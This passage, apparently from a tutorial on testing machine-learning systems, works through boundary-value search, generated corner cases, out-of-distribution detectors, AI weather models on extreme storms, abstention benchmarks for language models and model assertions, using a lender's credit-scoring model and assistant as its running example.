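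One of the tested programs converts a number of bytes into readable text. It turns 999,949,999 into "999.9 MB" and 999,950,000 into "1.0 GB". The outputs differ in length by two characters and the inputs differ by 1, so the quotient is 2. Dividing by the input difference leads the search to the exact boundary. For example, the pairs 99,949 and 99,951 and 99,949 and 99,950 cross the same boundary, but the first has a quotient of 0.5 and the second, closer pair has a quotient of 1.

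Dobslaw and colleagues ran both methods on four small functions, for 30 seconds or ten minutes at a time. On the byte converter they found 58 candidate pairs. They judged 21 to be boundaries a tester would expect and four to be unexpected, such as the step from "999.9 EB" to "1000.0 EB", where the program has no larger unit left. The other 33, such as the step from −9 to −10 bytes, were of little value. They also found that a function that classifies people by body mass index moves someone 1 cm tall from "underweight" to "severely obese" when their weight rises from 0 to 1 kg.

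The search can also return far too many candidates. For a function that returns the body mass index as a number, the ten-minute runs produced 227,899 different candidates, which the tool then sorted into five groups of similar pairs. None of the four functions had a formal specification, so Dobslaw and colleagues couldn't count how many candidates were faults. The functions also took only one to three whole numbers as input. In the journal version, Dobslaw, Feldt and Gomes de Oliveira Neto (2023) report interesting candidates for "a significant portion of the functions" they investigated.

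Later work tries to find more varied boundaries. *SETBVE* (Akbarova, Dobslaw and colleagues, 2025) rewards the search both for finding different kinds of behaviour and for finding high quotients. It found candidates that the baseline missed. Akbarova and colleagues report that the baseline typically stopped improving after 30 seconds, while their method was still improving in ten-minute runs.

The lender could explore its scoring model in the same way, using the difference between two scores as the output distance. The score from a tree-based model jumps a little at every split, so the tester should ignore jumps below, say, five percentage points. For each remaining pair, she has the options that Dobslaw and colleagues list for conventional programs: skip the pair, add it to the test suite, have the program corrected, clarify the specification, or change both the program and the specification.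 Correcting a learned model usually means retraining it, which moves the jumps, so she should run the search again afterwards.

### Boundaries between classes

For classifiers, *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) defines boundary inputs as samples near the decision boundary, where the model's confidences in the classes are balanced. Testers can't list such inputs from a table when the inputs are photographs, so researchers use image generators to create them.

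*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) presents Mimicry, a tool that generates inputs near a classifier's decision boundary. If a classifier recognises a handwritten 5 and ranks 6 as the next most likely digit, Mimicry generates a 6, blends the image generator's internal descriptions of the two digits, and adjusts the blend until the classifier assigns each digit a probability close to the target of 50%. An output of 52% for 5, 46% for 6 and 2% for 8 is √(0.02² + 0.04² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.05 away from that target, whereas a confident output of 98%, 1% and 1% is about 0.69 away.

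Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with two older tools, and Mimicry's tests came closer to the boundary on all five of their image collections. They also counted how often the original class dropped out of the classifier's top two, which makes a test useless for studying that class. On ten classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, this happened in 7% of Mimicry's tests and 59% of Sinvad's. Sinvad was the only older tool they could apply there.

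If people can't tell whether a scrawl is a 5 or a 6, a classifier's output of 50% for each is reasonable. That output is a failure only if people clearly see one digit.

If the lender approves everyone who scores below 10%, it also has a boundary between classes. Two nearly identical applicants with scores of 9.9% and 10.1% will get opposite decisions, which is unavoidable with any fixed limit. But if one applicant scores 6% for a loan of 12,000 euros and 14% for 12,001, the problem lies in the model. The tester should therefore explore the scores, because the decisions alone would look the same in both cases.

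### Boundaries in language systems

The lender's assistant accepts almost any text, so it has few numerical limits. The tester can still write pairs of messages on either side of a likely boundary and compare the answers.

| Boundary | Tests for the lender's assistant |
|---|---|
| Empty input | A blank message; a message that contains only "?" |
| Length limit | A message exactly at the limit and one a character longer, each with the question in its last sentence |
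| Dates | A payment due on 28 February and one due on 29 February; "03/04", which could mean 3 April or 4 March |
| Units | Interest of 1% a month and 1% a year; "1.500 euros", which means 1,500 to a German reader and 1.50 to an English one |
| Very large numbers | A loan of 100,000 euros, one of 100,001, and one with 15 zeros |
| Mixed languages | "Can you lower my Rate?", since *Rate* is German for an instalment |

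Several of these boundaries lie in the software around the language model. If that software cuts off a message at the limit, the model never receives the borrower's question and may answer a different one. A tester who sees only the strange answer could easily look for the fault in the model. The pair of messages at the length limit helps her locate it, because only one of them loses its last character.

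The program derivative is harder to apply to free text. "You may skip the July payment" and "You may not skip the July payment" differ only by the word "not", so a distance based on characters or compression would be tiny. Dobslaw and colleagues acknowledge that the text distances they considered are not sensitive to meaning. The lender could instead sort each answer into a few outcomes, such as "allowed", "not allowed" and "asks for more information", and count a change of outcome as a distance of 1.

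The assistant may also word its answer differently, or even change it, when it receives the same message twice, so the tester should send each message several times. If the assistant allows the July break in four out of ten runs for each version of a question, a different answer to one version in a single run is not evidence of a boundary.

Language models can help people write boundary tests for ordinary software. *Evaluating Large Language Models for the Generation of Unit Tests* (2025) studies how accurately and consistently they do so, and notes that a model could produce several tests in seconds. In *Understanding on the Edge*, Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt (2026) had GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, explain why the two inputs in each of 20 pairs lie on opposite sides of a boundary, and asked 27 software professionals to rate the explanations. On a five-point scale, 63.5% of the ratings were 4 or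 5 and 17% were 1 or 2.

One of the explanations, for a date function, contained an invented claim. The explanation's median correctness rating was 3, the neutral midpoint of the scale, so at least half of the raters did not mark it as incorrect. Testers who use a language model to explain boundary pairs should check its statements against the program before writing tests based on them.

### Where corner cases come from

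Boundary values give the tester extreme inputs, but she needs other sources to find the combinations that cause trouble. One source is the lender's staff. Loan officers may remember a pensioner who asked for 100,000 euros, or a graduate who took out three loans in the week before starting her first job. Such cases are realistic and easy to collect, but they are limited to those that staff remember and consider difficult.

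Incident records add cases that nobody predicted. Complaints, corrected typing errors and decisions that an employee overruled point to inputs that the system may have handled badly. Each record is a single case, so the tester should vary it. If a customer complained that the assistant misunderstood a payment due on 31 March, the tester can try the last days of other months. The records are incomplete, because a customer who receives a believable wrong answer has no reason to complain.

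Disagreement between models can reveal more of these unnoticed errors. The lender can score all its applications with the current model, last year's model and a simple formula, and look at the applicants on whom the three differ most. DeepXplore, described in the previous section, also found driving errors this way. The method fails when the models share a mistake, which is likely if the lender trained them all on the same approved loans.

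A search program can test applications beyond those that people have already submitted. The tester chooses a suspicious result to look for, for example a high probability of default for someone with a high income and few debts. The program starts from an ordinary applicant, changes one or two values, keeps the change if the result becomes more suspicious, and repeats this several thousand times. It needs the rule about starting work at 15 and every other limit on valid combinations, or it will drift towards applicants who can't exist.

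A written requirement can also serve as a source of tests. Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *RBT4DNN*, use requirements that consist of a condition and a permitted response. One of them forbids a driving model to accelerate when another vehicle is within 10 metres in front of it in the same lane. The method has three steps:

1. Software labels the training images with the terms in the requirement, such as "in the same lane".
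2. The developers take the images that meet the condition and use them to adapt an existing image generator.
3. The generator creates new images, and a program checks whether the model's responses to them are permitted.

The adaptation matters because the unmodified generator made mistakes that would have spoiled the tests. When Mozumder and colleagues gave it only a description of the condition, some of its images showed cars driving in the wrong direction.

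Mozumder and colleagues tried 19 requirements for models that recognise digits, detect eyeglasses or drive a simulated car. Trained classifiers, which make mistakes themselves, judged that the generated images met the stated condition 91.9% of the time. The tests produced failures for 17 of the 19 requirements. The failures also revealed a weak requirement, which was that the car must slow down if a red or yellow light controlled its lane. The model often broke this rule when the light was still far down the road. They suggest that a developer might add a distance, such as 25 metres.

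The lender can use this approach without an image generator. For a requirement about applicants over 70 with a debt-to-income ratio above 90%, a short program can generate as many valid combinations as the tester wants. For the assistant, a language model could write 100 messages in Turkish in which a borrower asks to skip a payment. An employee who reads Turkish would then have to check that each one is such a request.

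### Tests that prove nothing

If the scoring model returns 3% for an 18-year-old with 50 years in the job, nobody can say whether 3% is too low, because no such person exists and there is no reasonable score to compare it with. If the tester counts the score as a failure, the developers may spend a week improving the model's scores for applicants who cannot exist. The 1 cm tall person in the body-mass example is a similar case. Dobslaw and colleagues suggest dealing with many such jumps by limiting the permitted inputs.

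Invalid tests are harder to notice when software generates them. Another requirement in the study by Mozumder and colleagues was that the driving model should accelerate at a green light if no vehicle was within 10 metres ahead. About 11.3% of the tests failed. The researchers looked at 30 of the failures and found a vehicle within 10 metres in every one, so the requirement did not apply to those images.

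The false-positive rates below 11.5% in their summary are shares of all tests, not of failures. For this requirement, all 30 failures they inspected were false. By the zero-failure bound from the previous section, the share of genuine failures was unlikely to be above 9.5%. They then removed training images with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead and adapted the generator again. Only one of 1,000 new tests failed, and that image didn't meet the condition either.

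A tester should therefore check a random sample of failures for validity before reporting how many there are. Suppose a search finds 200 suspicious scores, and a loan officer decides that 12 out of 30 sampled applicants are impossible. The best estimate is that 40% of the 200 are invalid, but because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 25% to 58%. The officer should judge the applicants without seeing their scores, since a strange score could make the applicant seem strange too.

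For images, Weißl and colleagues recruited 30 people per collection through an online marketplace and kept about 20 of them after an attention check. The participants selected every class they recognised in a generated image, or "not applicable" if they recognised none. The researchers could then distinguish invalid images, in which nobody recognised any class, from valid images whose correct answer had changed. For example, if an image started as a 5 and now looks like a 6, a classifier that calls it a 6 has made no mistake. The participants confirmed that Mimicry produced valid images more often than the older tools, whose images were mainly corrupted or invalid.

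Changing an input in the lender's tests can change the correct answer in the same way. If a tester removes a zero from an income of 38,000 euros to imitate a typing error, she has also described a much poorer applicant. A higher score is then reasonable for the data the model received, even though it is wrong for the applicant who made the error. To test how the lender handles the error, she has to check whether the form asks the applicant to confirm the income.

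Automatic validity checks can also be too strict. A program that accepts only applicants who resemble past ones would remove the 18-year-old with 50 years in the job, but also the 19-year-old with an income of 480,000 euros, who could be a professional footballer. The lender wants to know how its model would score him. The tester should let software reject only cases that break a written rule, such as the one about starting work at 15, and ask a loan officer about the rest.

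## Testing on inputs unlike the training data

The lender's files may contain nobody like the 19-year-old footballer, but its scoring model still returns a probability for him. Before the tester can judge that output, she has to decide how a sensible system would handle an unfamiliar input. It could give a sound answer, express more uncertainty, ask a question or refuse. The reasonable response depends on how the input differs from the training data.

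### Three ways in which data can change

Sometimes the only change is in how often each kind of input appears. If the lender advertises to school leavers, the share of applicants under 21 might rise from 1% to 15%. Statisticians call this a *covariate shift*. Each young applicant is as likely to default as before, so the model should be as reliable for them as before, but its overall failure rate can change. If its scores are badly wrong for 10% of applicants under 21 and 1% of everyone else, the failure rate rises from about 1.1% to 2.4%. The lender therefore needs a new random sample before it quotes a zero-failure bound again.

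Machine-learning researchers often use the term more broadly, for any change to the inputs that doesn't change the right answer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples noisy images, cartoons instead of photographs, and typed instead of handwritten characters. A good system should handle these too.

A new kind of input is more difficult. In image recognition, a *semantic shift* occurs when a classifier receives an image that belongs to none of its classes, such as a picture of an aeroplane when its only possible outputs are "cat" and "dog". Both answers are wrong, so the only reasonable response is to refuse. The farmer who applies to the lender is a less extreme case, because he will either repay or default like anyone else. But the lender has no record of how income from a harvest affects repayment, so a reasonable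 output would be a wide range, such as 2% to 20%, or a request for more information. The scoring model can only return a single number, so the lender has to build this response into the software around it.

The link between input and answer can also change, which many researchers call *concept drift*. Suppose heating costs double. The 44-year-old who earns 38,000 euros still has the same five values on her application, but she has less money left each month, and the model's 6% is now too low. Because the applications look the same as before, the lender would have to notice the change from missed payments or the news, and treat every score as less certain until it has retrained the model. For the assistant, the right answer to "Can I skip July?" can change overnight if the lender abolishes payment breaks. The assistant should either use the current rules or tell the borrower that it can't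 confirm the answer.

### Building a test set of unfamiliar inputs

*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) divides unfamiliar test data into *generated* inputs, made by distorting familiar ones, and *collected* inputs, taken from another dataset. The lender could generate applications by raising every income by 30% to imitate several years of inflation. It could collect them by asking a cooperative bank for anonymised applications from farmers.

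A third method is to leave a group out of the training data on purpose. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) mentions researchers who did this with whole classes of images. The lender could retrain its model without any pensioners and then score the pensioners among its past borrowers. It knows which of them repaid, so it can check the scores. However, it learns only how this type of model treats a missing group, since the model it uses for lending was trained with pensioners.

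Each method requires the tester to decide when an input counts as unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs in steps and measured a network's accuracy, which fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. At the first step most answers were still right, and the results don't show whether those images were already out of distribution. Guérin and colleagues also cite a finding by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that even ordinary test images lie outside the region spanned by the training data, so by that standard only the training images are certain to be familiar.

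Collected data have a different weakness. If the familiar and unfamiliar images come from different collections, a detector can tell them apart by resolution or file compression without using their content. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) traces an inflated detection result to this problem. Similarly, if the cooperative bank rounds all incomes to the nearest thousand, a program could identify the farmers by the zeros at the end of their incomes.

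It is hard to establish that an input is unfamiliar to the lender's assistant. The underlying language model was trained on much of the web, and the supplier may not disclose which parts. A question that an employee made up this morning may have thousands of near-copies in old forum posts. The tester can be confident that an input is new only in a few situations, such as when the facts arose after the training data ends or the lender never published them. She could invent a type of loan with its own name and repayment rules, describe it to the assistant and ask questions about it. Although the loan would be new, the questions might still be easy, because most loans work alike.

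### How detectors measure unfamiliarity

An *OOD detector* calculates how unfamiliar an input looks and flags it if the result crosses a threshold. A company can use one while a system is running, to trigger a fallback, or during testing, to find inputs worth examining. Many detectors need only the numbers that a classifier produces anyway. Its last layer gives each class a raw score, called a *logit*, and the *softmax* function converts these into probabilities. With three classes and logits *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃, the probability of the first class is

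*p*₁ = exp(*z*₁) ÷ (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + exp(*z*₃)).

The simplest detector takes the largest of these probabilities, the *maximum softmax probability*, and treats a low value as a sign of an unfamiliar input. The *energy score* uses the sum itself:

*E* = −ln(exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + exp(*z*₃)).

A lower energy means that the input looks more familiar. Suppose a classifier sorts borrowers' messages into missed payments, early repayment and complaints, and two messages produce these logits:

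| Logits | Sum of exponentials | Top probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 1, 0 | 403.4 + 2.7 + 1.0 = 407.1 | 0.99 | −6.01 |
| 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 | 3.3 + 2.7 + 2.5 = 8.5 | 0.39 | −2.14 |

Both detectors rate the first message as more familiar, but they can disagree when all the logits are low. A third message with logits of 1, −4 and −5 again has a top probability of 0.99, because softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. But its energy is −1.01, so the energy detector rates it as less familiar than either of the others.

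Other detectors measure distance. A network turns each input into a list of internal numbers, or *features*, before it calculates the logits. The *Mahalanobis distance* compares an input's features *f* with the average features *μ* of each class in the training data:

*D* = the smallest value, over all classes, of (*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*),

where Σ describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. If they vary independently, the formula is simple: divide each difference by that feature's standard deviation, square the results and add them up. A related method looks up the training examples whose features are closest to the new input and measures how far away they are.

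Researchers usually report two figures for a detector. The *AUROC* is the chance that the detector rates a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. The *FPR95* is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

### Unfamiliar inputs that look familiar

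The lender can try the distance method on its applications. If its scoring model consists of decision trees, there are no logits or internal features, but the tester can use the inputs themselves. Suppose past borrowers have an average age of 42, an income of 38,000 euros and a loan of 12,000, with standard deviations of 12 years, 16,000 euros and 8,000 euros, and that these vary independently. The 45-year-old farmer with an income of 40,000 and a loan of 20,000 has a distance of

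0.25² + 0.125² + 1² ≈ 1.1.

For the 19-year-old footballer with an income of 480,000 and a loan of 12,000, it is about 767. The detector flags the footballer and accepts the farmer. No threshold can correct this, because none of the inputs shows that the farmer farms.

Li and colleagues found the same problem inside neural networks. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then tested it on images of dogs. Training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the network represented both animals with nearly the same features. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from images of the training classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, little better than chance.

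Detectors based on probabilities can also make the opposite mistake and flag familiar inputs that are ambiguous. "I can't pay in July and nobody answers the phone" is both about a missed payment and a complaint. The classifier may split its probability between the two classes, and a detector would then flag the message even if the lender receives ten like it every day. Li and colleagues tested this with photographs that contain several objects. The classifier's predictions were much less certain for these than for other familiar photographs, and the detectors could barely distinguish them from photographs of unknown classes, with an AUROC of around 60%.

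Some detectors draw a box around the features of the training data and accept everything inside it. *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to find the empty corners of these boxes. In one example, the first feature ranges from 0 to 1 and the second from 2 to 3, but no training example is low in both. The detector would accept an input with features of 0.05 and 2.05 because each value is within its range, even though the combination is far from any training example.

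A box with *n* features has 2ⁿ corners, so 50 features give more than a million billion corners. Cheng and colleagues encoded the training examples as strings of zeros and ones, which let them find the corners furthest from all the examples without listing every corner. In tests with handwritten digits and traffic signs, the networks were overconfident in these corners. Cheng and colleagues then retrained the last layers to give every class a low probability there while keeping the networks' predictions for the training data.

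### What the benchmarks show

Detectors do well on inputs that differ greatly from the training data and much worse on similar ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) presents a detector for a system that sorts everyday photographs into 1,000 classes. On close-up pictures of textures, it reaches an AUROC of 96.7% and an FPR95 of 18.2%. On NINCO, a collection of objects that resemble the known classes, the AUROC is 84.2% and the FPR95 is 60.9%, which means the detector accepts about three in five unfamiliar images as familiar. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses a language model that can process images and reports an average AUROC of 99.6% and an FPR95 of 4.3%, but these figures are for dissimilar images. Both papers evaluate their own methods.

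Azeem and colleagues compared existing detectors on a network trained to read handwritten digits. The table gives the AUROC in percent for four of them. The detector GradNorm uses the network's gradients, the quantities that guide its training.

| Unfamiliar input | Softmax | Energy | GradNorm | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with random noise | 61 | 65 | 89 | 66 |
| Digits with increased contrast | 46 | 41 | 20 | 49 |
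| Digits with inverted colours | 56 | 21 | 0 | 100 |
| Rotated digits | 62 | 61 | 79 | 67 |
| Japanese characters | 82 | 82 | 84 | 97 |

GradNorm is the best detector in this comparison on noise, yet it scores every inverted digit as more familiar than the ordinary digits. An average across the rows would hide this failure. A tester should choose a detector by its results on the kinds of change she expects, and keep a separate set of each kind for the final check.

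The result also depends on how developers trained the model. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on eight sets of unfamiliar images, using 56 versions of the same image-recognition network that differed only in their training. No detector was best in every case. The kind of unfamiliar image explained 34% of the variation in the results, and the pairing of a particular detector with a particular version of the network explained another 21%. Detection improved as the network became more accurate, up to the standard version's accuracy of about 76%, then became slightly worse on average. A lender that switches to a more accurate model should therefore test its detector again.

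### Two criticisms of OOD detection

Guérin and colleagues object that the real danger is wrong outputs, not unfamiliar inputs, since a model can be right about an unfamiliar input or wrong about a familiar one. To measure the difference, they simulated a *perfect* OOD detector, which was possible because they knew where each image came from. They tested two networks on three familiar datasets, each paired with nine sets of unfamiliar images, for a total of 54 experiments. Even in the 18 experiments where the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, the perfect detector usually missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also misclassified some familiar images. With distorted images, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

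They recommend judging detectors by how many of the model's errors they catch, which they call *out-of-model-scope* detection. This choice can greatly change a detector's score. Krumpl and colleagues report that GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from many layers of a network, separated unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones with an average AUROC of 89.7%. But it scored 50.0%, the same as guessing, at separating the network's mistakes on familiar images from its correct answers. The maximum softmax probability scored 84.8% on that task.

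The lender will find this recommendation hard to follow because counting errors requires known answers. Guérin and colleagues could use labelled images, but nobody knows the right score for the footballer. The tester can use plausibility rules instead and count how many rule-breaking outputs the detector would have stopped. This count excludes wrong outputs that break no rule, but it is still closer to what the lender wants to know than a count of unfamiliar applicants.

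Li and colleagues criticize the detectors themselves. Feature-based detectors measure whether an input produces unusual features, and logit-based detectors measure whether the model is unsure which class to choose. They argue that neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution, and that training a classifier only on familiar classes does not teach it to tell. Across 14 image models, logit-based detectors had an average FPR95 of over 60%. On the language task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, more than 90% of the examples from two other datasets passed as familiar.

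Li and colleagues also examine the usual remedies:

- **Larger models.** They trained a simple classifier directly on the features of familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector could do in advance. Even with the features of a very large model that had learned from internet-scale data, it still made errors of over 5% on a difficult test set.
- **An extra class for "anything else".** They taught a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It then assigned bottles and cans to the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.
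- **Training for uncertainty on unusual examples.** This helped on most tests with new classes, but it lowered accuracy on distorted images by more than ten percentage points.
- **Estimating how common an input is.** A model of the familiar data gives the probability *p*(*x*) of an input *x*. To decide whether *x* is unfamiliar, one would have to compare this with its probability under the unfamiliar data, which nobody knows beforehand.

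They advise deciding first whether a system should handle a change or detect it. A detector that flags every noisy photograph works against a model that developers have trained to ignore noise.

Researchers who still use detectors make more modest claims for them. Krumpl and colleagues consider the top-ranked methods reliable for networks with standard training, and recommend methods based on distances or feature statistics for networks trained in other ways. Guérin and colleagues stress that most existing detectors can also be used to catch errors without modification. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on camera-assisted aircraft landing, takes the same position. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes also checking whether the model's internal features include those its output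 normally relies on. An image can look valid and lead to a confident output even when these features are missing.

None of this refutes Li and colleagues' point that some errors remain whichever detector is used, but a detector doesn't have to be perfect to be worth running. If it flags the footballer, an employee looks at his application, which takes little effort. The farmer's unremarkable distance of 1.1, however, shouldn't be treated as evidence that his score is sound.

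The lender also can't know what share of unfamiliar applicants its detector catches. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) explains that developers can measure a detector's false alarms on familiar data, but have no representative sample of everything unfamiliar. The effectiveness of a simple check for a known problem is easier to measure. In the paper's example, half of all cases outside a driving system's intended scope occur because the car has left Germany, and a location check detects this 99% of the time, so it catches at least 49.5% of all such cases. Similarly, a question about employment on the lender's application form would identify farmers.

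### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasting is a good field for studying unfamiliar inputs because forecasts can be checked within days. Conventional models solve physical equations, while AI models learn from decades of past weather. The AI models now often match or beat the conventional ones on ordinary days. The concern is how they perform on *gray swans*, which *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) defines as plausible extreme events that nobody has observed.

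Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether the AI weather model FourCastNet could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data, in a 2025 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They trained several versions of the model, including one on all the data and another on data without tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale. They then tested both on category 5 storms. The version trained without strong storms could not forecast them accurately. It had not learned to extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones. Its overall accuracy did not reveal this failure, because it forecast global weather about as well as the version trained on all the data.

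Other versions were trained without strong storms from only one ocean region. They still had some skill at forecasting strong storms there, which suggests that they had transferred what they learned from strong storms elsewhere. In a later paper on Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024, Sun and colleagues call this *translocation*. An event that is new to a region can therefore still resemble events from other regions in the model's training data.

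Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found that a physics-based model outperformed AI models on record-breaking weather extremes. AI models can also have difficulty with storms that behave unusually, even if they aren't especially strong. According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than conventional models overall between 2020 and 2024 but did worse on rare tracks with a sudden turn, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

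More recent models look better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) used 178 tropical cyclones to test three AI models that forecast a range of possible outcomes. It compared them with the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble, scoring the whole range of each forecast against what happened. The two models it describes as operational improved on the ensemble by a larger percentage near cyclones than across the globe, which counts against the idea that AI models are generally poor at extremes. But an average over 178 cyclones can't show how a model would handle a storm stronger than any in its training data, so the concern raised by Sun and colleagues remains.

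In 2024, Hakim and Masanam gave Pangu-Weather artificial situations unlike anything in its training data, such as an averaged, steady atmosphere with a single disturbance added. These situations have never occurred, so there was no recorded outcome to compare the forecasts with, but physical theory predicts what kind of response should follow. For example, a sufficiently strong low-pressure area over the warm Atlantic should grow into a hurricane, but not if the air contains no moisture. The model's responses were physically realistic in all the experiments.

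These were plausibility tests in the strict sense, and their favourable result doesn't contradict the findings on category 5 storms, because a model can produce the right kind of response at the wrong strength. A tester who checks only whether a hurricane forms would pass a model that forecasts a category 3 storm instead of a category 5.

Testers can also create extreme storms from real ones. Hakim and Agrawal started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They used a weather model that calculates how small changes to the starting conditions affect the outcome, and adjusted those conditions step by step. The altered Fiona turned west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's, which indicates a more intense storm. They found similar cases for four other hurricanes. Such storms are useful test inputs, but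 their course is also a model's output, so a tester would want to confirm it with a second, physics-based model before counting a different forecast from the model being tested as a failure.

The lender can repeat the missing-storms experiment with its loans. It removes all loans with a debt-to-income ratio above 60% from the training data, retrains the model and scores the borrowers above 80%, whose repayment it knows. A model made of decision trees will probably give these borrowers much the same scores as borrowers at 60%, because its last split on the ratio lies below 60% and higher ratios don't change the score. The lender should expect the model it uses to level off in the same way where its training data end.

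### Questions without an answer

For a language model, refusing to answer or asking for more information is often the right reaction. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, call this *abstention* and include answers that express uncertainty or point out a false assumption. Their benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, mixed with answerable ones. It distinguishes six situations, which also occur at the lender:

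| Situation | Example for the lender's assistant |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | "Will interest rates be lower in ten years?" |
| False premise | "Which month can I skip for free?", if the contract allows no breaks |
| Outdated knowledge | "What do you charge for a new loan today?" |
| Matter of opinion | "Is a big wedding worth going into debt for?" |
| Missing facts | "I owe 10,000 euros at 1% a month. When will I be debt-free?" |
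| Unclear intention | "Can I change it?" |

Kirichenko and colleagues created some of the questions by deleting the information before the final question in mathematics and science problems, and kept the originals for comparison. They used a smaller language model to judge whether each response was an abstention, then measured *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

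None of the 20 models did well on every set of questions. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Within the Llama family, increasing model size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect. Training models to reason step by step made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. These models often invented the missing information. Some included doubts in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer. An instruction describing when to abstain helped models with and without this training, and didn't cause many unnecessary refusals.

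*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) supports part of this explanation. It found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't, and it proposes a method to improve this. If that is right, models answer unanswerable questions more because of how training has taught them to respond than because they fail to recognise them.

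AbstentionBench tested models including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which their developers have since replaced, so its figures are weak evidence of how often a current assistant would abstain. The lender can still use the method by writing 100 questions, each in an answerable and an unanswerable version. For the question about the 10,000 euros, the answerable version would include the monthly payment.

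The set needs answerable questions as well as unanswerable ones because an assistant that refuses everything would have a recall of 100%. Suppose the lender's assistant abstains on 60 of the unanswerable questions and five of the answerable ones. Its recall is 60%, and its *precision*, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, is 60 out of 65, or 92%. An assistant that refuses everything would have a precision of only 50%. If the lender then adds an instruction to abstain more often, it should run both halves of the set again.

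An automatic judge adds its own errors. The AbstentionBench judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time on a sample of responses. If a judge mislabels 12% of abstentions and 12% of answers, an assistant that abstains on 90% of unanswerable questions will appear to abstain on only about 80%. With 100 pairs, an employee can read all 200 answers in a day and doesn't need the judge.

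## Writing rules that a reasonable output must satisfy

An employee can read 200 answers in a day, but not the answers for the tens of thousands of fictional applicants that a search program might generate overnight. The lender needs rules that a program can check for those answers. Some rules apply to one output at a time, while others compare several outputs or compare the model with a simpler one. Most rules need a tolerance, which is how far an output may deviate before it fails.

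### Rules for a single output

| Rule | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Type: the score is a number | An empty result | Any wrong number |
| Range: the score lies between 0 and 1 | A score of 1.3 | A score of 0.02 for someone who cannot repay |
| Sum: the repayments in a plan add up to the loan | A plan that continues after the borrower has cleared the debt | A correct plan for the wrong loan |
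| Legal limit: suppose the law caps the fee for early repayment at 1% | A quoted fee of 3% | A quoted fee of 1% when the contract charges none |

Even a simple check that a score lies between 0 and 1 can miss an invalid result. Many programs represent the result of an invalid calculation, such as 0 divided by 0, with a special value called "not a number". A check that rejects only scores below 0 or above 1 lets this value through, because it is neither. It is safer to accept only scores that are at least 0 and at most 1, since "not a number" fails both conditions.

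Units need a separate check. If the model returns percentages where the lender's software expects fractions, a score of 6 fails the range check, but a score of 0.5, meaning 0.5%, passes and the software reads it as 50%. The tester can find this mistake by scoring a batch of ordinary applicants, since most of their scores would be above 1.

Checking sums can expose errors in answers that look reasonable. The borrower who owes 10,000 euros at 1% a month and pays 286.94 euros a month needs a little over 43 months to repay the loan. An answer of 50 months passed the earlier rule that faster repayment must lower the total cost. Suppose the lender requires the assistant to add a month-by-month plan to every such answer. A program recalculates the interest and adds up the part of each payment that reduces the debt. The total reaches 10,000 euros in month 44, so a plan with 50 payments fails. Rounding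 can shift each monthly figure by up to half a cent, or 22 cents over 44 months, so the program can tolerate a difference of up to 22 cents.

Mathematical and legal limits usually need no tolerance beyond rounding. Limits based on experience are harder to set. Before the lender adopts a rule that no score should be below 0.5%, it should count how many ordinary applicants have scores that break it. If 2% do, 10,000 similar test applicants will produce about 200 alarms even if the model has no fault.

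### Model assertions

Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, gave such checks a general form. A *model assertion* is a small program that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns either yes or no, or a score for how serious the suspected error is. They wrote six, including these:

- A car that a detector finds in one video frame should not vanish in the next and reappear in the one after.
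- Three vehicles should not overlap heavily in the same image.
- A heart-rhythm classifier should not switch to another class and back within 30 seconds, because European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal to diagnose the condition in question.
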